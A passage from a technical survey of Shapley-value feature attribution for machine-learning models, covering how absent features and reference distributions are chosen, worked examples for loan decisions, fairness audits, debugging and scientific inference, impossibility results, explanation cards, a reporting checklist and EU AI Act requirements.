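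- Put a placeholder in its position. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a special mask token.
- Keep the token but stop the model from attending to it, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does to avoid the side effects of deletion.
- Let the token take any value in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's own probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses this idea for a score outside the Shapley framework. It resembles the conditional game, with the language model supplying the distribution.

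Placeholders can also have side effects. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) reports an extreme case for DNABERT-2, a model that reads DNA in tokens of several letters. Sequences of 512 letters averaged 111.5 tokens. Replacing 20 letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, raised the average to 142.3, and replacing 300 raised it to 445.9. The model's response to missing letters therefore includes its response to having the sequence split into tokens very differently.

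Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study a more general side effect of hiding features, a shift in predictions towards a particular class. In one of their examples, covering irrelevant parts of a brain scan changes the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour remains visible. They count special mask tokens among the causes of this bias. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* describes its mask token as free of such artefacts, but that claim is hard to accept for a model that was not trained on the token.

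Their remedy adjusts the model's output scores with a linear function and leaves the model itself unchanged. They fit this function so that the adjusted prediction for a partly hidden input matches the model's original prediction for the full input. On brain scans, the adjustment improved SHAP's explanations on a standard test of whether the top-ranked features are enough to preserve the prediction. But the surrogate models that estimate the conditional game have almost the same training goal, so the adjustment also moves the explanation towards the conditional game as well as removing an error.

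When a language model generates text by random sampling, the same coalition can have a different value each time. *llmSHAP* (2025) examines how this randomness undermines the Shapley axioms and restores them with deterministic variants of the calculation.

The treatment of absent tokens doesn't affect every conclusion. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares attribution methods by removing the tokens they rank highest. It reports that, on LLaMA and Qwen models, its methods ranked the same against their rivals whether these tokens were replaced with padding or had their internal representations set to zero. The test changed only how the attributions were scored, not the attributions themselves, so it doesn't show whether attributions computed with padding would match those computed with zeros.

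## Principles for choosing a game

Researchers have defended their choices of payout, players, reference and treatment of absent features on four grounds: the properties attributions should have, the question someone wants answered, the action the explanation will support, and how reliably one can estimate the result. Each ground settles some of these choices but not others.

### Four grounds for a choice

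Someone who is sure that an explanation must satisfy a particular model-level property can use it to rule out games. Requiring that unused features always get zero rules out the conditional game, the causal game and ManifoldShap. Requiring that models with the same outputs on real data get the same explanation rules out the baseline and marginal games. But someone who insists on zero for unused features can still pick any reference distribution, and no property of this kind determines the payout. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents the choice between explanations as largely a choice between sets of axioms. This leaves the problem of choosing the axioms, because few people prefer one axiom to another until they know what the explanation is for.

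Raskutti and colleagues choose a game according to the question being asked, starting with what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. The baseline and marginal games fit if it means that the model's function ignores the feature, the conditional game if it means that knowing the feature never helps predict the output, and the causal game if it means that changing the feature in the world would not change the prediction. A contrastive question, as in "formulate, approximate, explain", also supplies the reference. This is the most useful of the four grounds, but the chosen game may still not answer the question. For example, a feature can get a value of zero in the causal game because its effects cancel, and Raskutti and colleagues know of no work that shows how common this is.

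Choosing a game by starting from the intended action is more demanding. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, recommend defining the task concretely before choosing a method. Doing so can show that no game is needed, because one can often test the action directly on the model. This approach gives less guidance when nobody has a particular action in mind, as when a law only requires a lender to give reasons.

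Reliability is better used to rule out a game than to choose one. The baseline game is the easiest to compute, but it doesn't answer every question. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a conclusion can be stable and still concern the wrong kind of relevance. But even an analyst who wants conditional attributions should not report them without a believable model of how the features depend on one another.

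For tabular data, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the marginal version of TreeSHAP by default and the conditional version when a correlation is structural, for example because two columns are functionally related. The default is reasonable for explaining a model, but the exception is harder to apply because the obvious alternative in the software, path-dependent TreeSHAP, does not compute the conditional game.

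The table applies these grounds to four common tasks.

| Task | Payout | Players | Reference | Absent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a rejected applicant what to change | Score that the bank compares with its cut-off | Features the applicant can change | An accepted profile within the applicant's reach | Baseline game |
| Auditing for use of a protected attribute | Decision or score | The attribute, its close proxies as one group, and the other features | Members of the other group | Marginal game, with the conditional game alongside |
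| Debugging a wrong prediction | Error of the prediction | Fields as they enter the model | A similar case that the model got right | Baseline game |
| Learning about the world | Reduction in error when predicting the real outcome | Measured variables, with near-duplicates grouped | The population under study | Conditional game, or a causal one for questions about effects |

### Telling a rejected applicant what to change

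The applicant wants to know how the bank's model would respond to a different application, which is a question about the function the model computes. The baseline game suits this question, with a reference profile that keeps the applicant's age and anything else they can't change. If one change would cause others, as when a qualification raises income, the reference profile should include those changes too.

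The attributions still don't show which changes would be enough to get an applicant accepted. Suppose an applicant has low income and low savings. One bank requires both to be high, while another requires only one of them. Each bank's model outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". If the baseline is an accepted applicant with high income and high savings, the two features each get an attribution of −½ at both banks. But raising income alone would get the applicant accepted only at the second bank.

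Running each model on the two half-changed applications shows the difference. The applicant therefore needs a counterfactual explanation, a nearby input that the model would accept. The attributions can supplement it by showing how the gap in score is divided among the features. They do not justify telling the applicant to work first on the feature with the largest attribution, and an attribution of zero for age does not show that the model ignores age.

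### Auditing for a protected attribute

The simplest test of whether a model uses sex is to switch that field in every record, leave the other fields unchanged and count the decisions that change. The marginal game also shows how much of the difference between a man's score and women's scores is attributed to sex itself and how much to other features. Close proxies should be grouped as a single player so that nobody can dilute their share by adding more of them.

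The auditor usually also wants to know whether the model treats men and women differently through other features, so it makes sense to report the marginal and conditional games side by side. Both must start from the same average output, or the results will differ just because their totals differ. For this comparison, the marginal game should draw its references from all applicants, as the conditional game does.

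The linear example shows how to interpret a disagreement. Suppose x₁ is the protected attribute, its correlation with x₂ is 0.8, and the explained input is (1,1).

| Model | Marginal attribution of x₁ | Conditional attribution of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| f = x₁ | 1 | 0.6 |
| f = x₂ − ⅔x₁ | −0.67 | 0 |

In the first row, the attribute gets credit only through its correlation with x₂, so the auditor should ask whether x₂ is a legitimate basis for the decision. In the last row, the model penalises the attribute directly, but the conditional game gives it zero credit because people with a high x₁ also tend to have a high x₂, which raises their scores enough to offset the penalty. An auditor who computed only the conditional game would miss the direct penalty.

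A model can still be unfair when both the marginal and the conditional game give the protected attribute zero. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the protected attribute is x₂ = x₁², and the model is a linear function of x₁ alone. If f = x₁, the marginal game gives x₂ zero because the model doesn't use it, and the conditional game gives it zero because the average output is 0 in both groups. But a lender that accepts scores above 1.5 would accept half of the group with x₂ = 4 and nobody from the group with x₂ = 1.

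The problem appears when the payout is the decision rather than the score. The attribute's conditional attribution is then ⅛ for members of the first group and −⅛ for members of the second, while its marginal attribution stays at zero.

Mougan and colleagues propose looking at the attributions of all the other features instead. They train a second classifier to guess a person's group from these attributions. If the attributions are independent of group, the classifier can do no better than chance. Independence also guarantees that both groups have the same distribution of outputs, because each output is the sum of its attributions plus a constant.

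This test detects differences that cancel in the output, but it is strict. In another example, the model adds two features. One group tends to score high on the first and low on the second, the other group has the reverse pattern, and the totals have the same distribution. Mougan and colleagues count this as unequal treatment, although the model applies the same formula to everyone. The test therefore shows that the features contribute differently to the two groups' scores, which may or may not be objectionable.

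An auditor must decide which kind of fairness is at stake before choosing a test. Raskutti and colleagues match the standard fairness criteria to different kinds of irrelevance. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute would not change the prediction. An auditor can't establish any of these from a zero attribution in a single game, and a nonzero attribution isn't enough to establish unlawful discrimination.

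Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, because retraining the model with a different random seed can change the conclusion. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to certify a training procedure, but less of one for an auditor checking a single deployed model. If a model trained with one seed relies on a proxy and a model trained with another doesn't, their audits should differ.

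### Debugging a model

A developer investigating a wrong prediction wants to find the cause, so the payout should be the error, not the prediction. The players should be the individual columns the model receives, since a fault may affect only one of several columns derived from the same quantity. Unrealistic mixed inputs are less of a problem here, because the developer is studying the function itself and can inspect any output that seems odd.

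The reference should be chosen carefully. Suppose a model adds two inputs whose correct values are 47 and 0, and the true outcome is 47. A fault in the data pipeline sets the second input to 20, so the model outputs 67 and the squared error is 400. A positive attribution means that an input raises the error.

| Reference | Error at the reference | First input | Faulty input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), a very different case | 2,209 | −1,269 | −540 |
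| (45,0), a similar case | 4 | 36 | 360 |

Compared with the distant reference, the faulty input appears to improve the prediction, because anything that raises the output from 0 brings it closer to 47. If the similar case is the reference instead, the explanation attributes nearly all of the error to that input.

Even with a good reference, the input with the largest attribution is only the first place to look. That input might be correct, and the model might have learned the wrong response to it. The developer can confirm a suspected input error by correcting the input and running the model again, and a suspected flaw in the model by testing it on other cases.

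### Learning about the world

A scientist cares about the real outcome, so the payout should be the reduction in error when predicting it. The reference should be the population under study. The conditional game fits because it credits a variable for the information it carries, even if a particular model took that information from another column. Near-duplicate variables should form one player.

Even so, a positive attribution doesn't mean that a variable is associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that both marginal and conditional SHAP give credit to suppressors that have no statistical association with the outcome. For example, suppose one instrument records a signal Y plus independent noise N, X₁ = Y + N, and another records only the noise, X₂ = N, where Y and N each have variance 1. The model f = X₁ − X₂ predicts Y perfectly. In the conditional loss game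 with squared error, X₁ alone removes half of the error, X₂ alone removes none, and together they remove all of it. The attributions are therefore 0.75 for X₁ and 0.25 for X₂.

So a quarter of the credit goes to a variable that is independent of Y. That fairly describes the variable's value for prediction, because nobody could subtract the noise without it. But reporting the variable as a marker of Y would be a mistake, and treating it as a cause of Y would be a worse one.

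Answering causal questions requires either a causal graph, as in do-Shapley, or an experiment. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomly assigned feature is independent of the outcome exactly when intervening on it has no effect on the outcome. They also distinguish direct effects from indirect ones, as when switching off one gene changes another's activity only through other genes. They suggest that direct effects are closer to what drug developers need, although a drug can also work through intermediate genes.

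A scientist should also avoid relying on one trained model. Caraker and colleagues define three properties for rankings of features by average importance. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the model's attributions, stable if retraining doesn't change it, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. When two features are interchangeable in the data, some equally good models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A faithful and complete ranking must then differ between those models, so it can't be stable. A computer has checked the proof. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

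One remedy is to average the importances over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when the data can't separate two features. This is good advice for science, since the data support a tie. It is the wrong remedy for a rejected applicant or an auditor, because the average describes none of the individual models, including the one that made the decision.

### What attributions cannot reveal

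Some sceptics argue that no choice of game would make attributions suitable for most practical questions. In the best-known result, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees a model's attributions for one input and must decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near that input, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the attribution method must be linear and complete (here, the same as efficient), as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. Second, the set of models that the user considers possible must be moderately rich, which means roughly that a model's behaviour near the input leaves enough freedom in its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Under these conditions, no way of using the attributions to decide between two hypotheses can guarantee better results than random guessing.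 The guaranteed accuracy when the first hypothesis is true and the guaranteed accuracy when the second is true add up to at most 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let f(x) = x. At x = 0.9, the feature's attribution is the output minus the average output, or 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Now suppose the model outputs 1.8 − x between 0.8 and 1 instead. The output at 0.9 and the average are unchanged, so the attribution is still 0.4, but raising the feature near 0.9 now lowers the output. With only one feature, the marginal, conditional and causal games are identical, so switching between them can't make the attribution reflect this change.

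The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. It also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is simple. In a linear model, for example, a feature above its mean with a positive marginal attribution must have a positive coefficient. The theorem doesn't show that the attributions are incorrect either, since 0.4 is the right share of the difference from the average under both models.

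The theorem concerns what a user can infer from complete and linear attributions. Later papers have overstated it. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although Shapley values have both properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as a proof that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to identifying spurious features and advising people how to change a decision. Instead of attributions, they propose evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for the task. For example, a user can test whether raising income would help by raising it in the input and checking the output. The case for this approach is strong when the question is about one or two specific changes and the user can run the model. Attributions remain useful for other questions, such as how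 to divide the change in a forecast among several inputs that changed at once.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions on other inputs that the prediction being explained leaves possible. Attributions from the marginal game are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. An explanation can therefore become useful when it comes with further facts about the model.

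### Explanation cards

In June 2026 several of the same researchers proposed a way to supply those facts. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls for whoever provides an explanation to attach a card listing which conclusions the recipient can draw from it.

Their card for a rejected loan applicant accompanies a counterfactual explanation from a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, opening a savings account and saving 100 Deutschmarks or more will work, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but changes in other features, such as job or number of dependants, may alter the decision. Without the card, few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could undo the benefit of saving.

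The card for SHAP is for a doctor who wants to understand a model that predicts heart disease. In the example, a 43-year-old patient's age gets an attribution of −0.22, while a 53-year-old's gets zero. The doctor can't conclude from this that the 43-year-old's predicted risk would be higher at 53, because changing the age can also change the attributions of the other features. In one of the paper's examples, the attribution of age rises with age among similar patients while the patient's predicted risk falls.

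The provider must therefore disclose three things for each feature:

- the attributions of similar patients, in this case the 50 nearest in the data
- a curve fitted to those attributions, as an estimate of the feature's effect on the prediction
- the largest and smallest changes in prediction when one varies that feature alone for each of these patients

If the gap between the largest and smallest changes is wide, the doctor should not read the attributions as effects of age. Günther and colleagues also prove that if each attribution depends almost entirely on its own feature, the model is close to a sum of separate functions of the features. If the average leftover variance is at most ε for each of d features, the mean squared error of that approximation is at most d²ε. This bound grows quickly with the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, it allows a typical error of 0.1,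 which is large for a predicted probability.

The cards use the marginal game but don't address whether it was the right choice. Their main contribution is to make the provider, who can run the model, responsible for checking a recipient's likely interpretations.

### A reporting checklist

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* addresses other researchers instead. Its checklist, from July 2026, asks an analyst to report ten items:

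1. The model, its training, and the output being explained
2. What counts as a feature, any grouping, and any processing before display
3. The reference input or distribution
4. The value function
5. The path or the method of sampling coalitions
6. Which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't
7. The approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
8. The results of a sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when one randomises the model's parameters
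9. A measure of faithfulness or stability
10. The known problems likely to apply

Items 1 to 4 cover the four choices that define the game, so readers can use them to tell whether two studies computed the same thing. The survey also gives a protocol for methods that disagree: check that they explain the same output with the same features, then compare their value functions and references, then measure each method's approximation error. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after all these checks. When an analyst reports the marginal and conditional games together, the value functions differ on purpose, so only the other checks matter.

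The checklist's example shows how easy it is to fill in an item wrongly. It describes a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained by marginal TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows, and reports "exact computation; no sampling error". The computation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but if the rows were sampled from the training data, the choice of rows still adds sampling error.

None of the ten items covers the decision the explanation is meant to support. An analyst could therefore complete the list accurately for the rejected applicant and still have used an unsuitable reference, such as all applicants. Stating the purpose before the first item would let readers judge the other items against it.

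### Regulators and users

EU law requires explanations in some cases but does not specify the method. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article mentions a value function or a reference. Günther and colleagues report that the requirements for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

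European standards bodies are now writing technical standards that may provide more detail, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Researchers have also offered their own readings of the law, which are not regulatory guidance. Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help meet both articles. Caraker and colleagues argue that providers must disclose unstable rankings, because Article 13 covers known and foreseeable circumstances that may create risks.

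There is little direct evidence on whether the choice of game changes what people decide. The user studies described earlier measured which explanations people found clear or helpful. Günther and colleagues cite a study in which lay users found counterfactuals easier to understand when they were given as ranges of acceptable values, but that study didn't compare games. They leave open how people naturally interpret explanations and whether cards reduce their mistakes, as questions for future work. A useful experiment would use different games to explain the same decision to loan applicants or auditors, then record what they did next and whether it worked.
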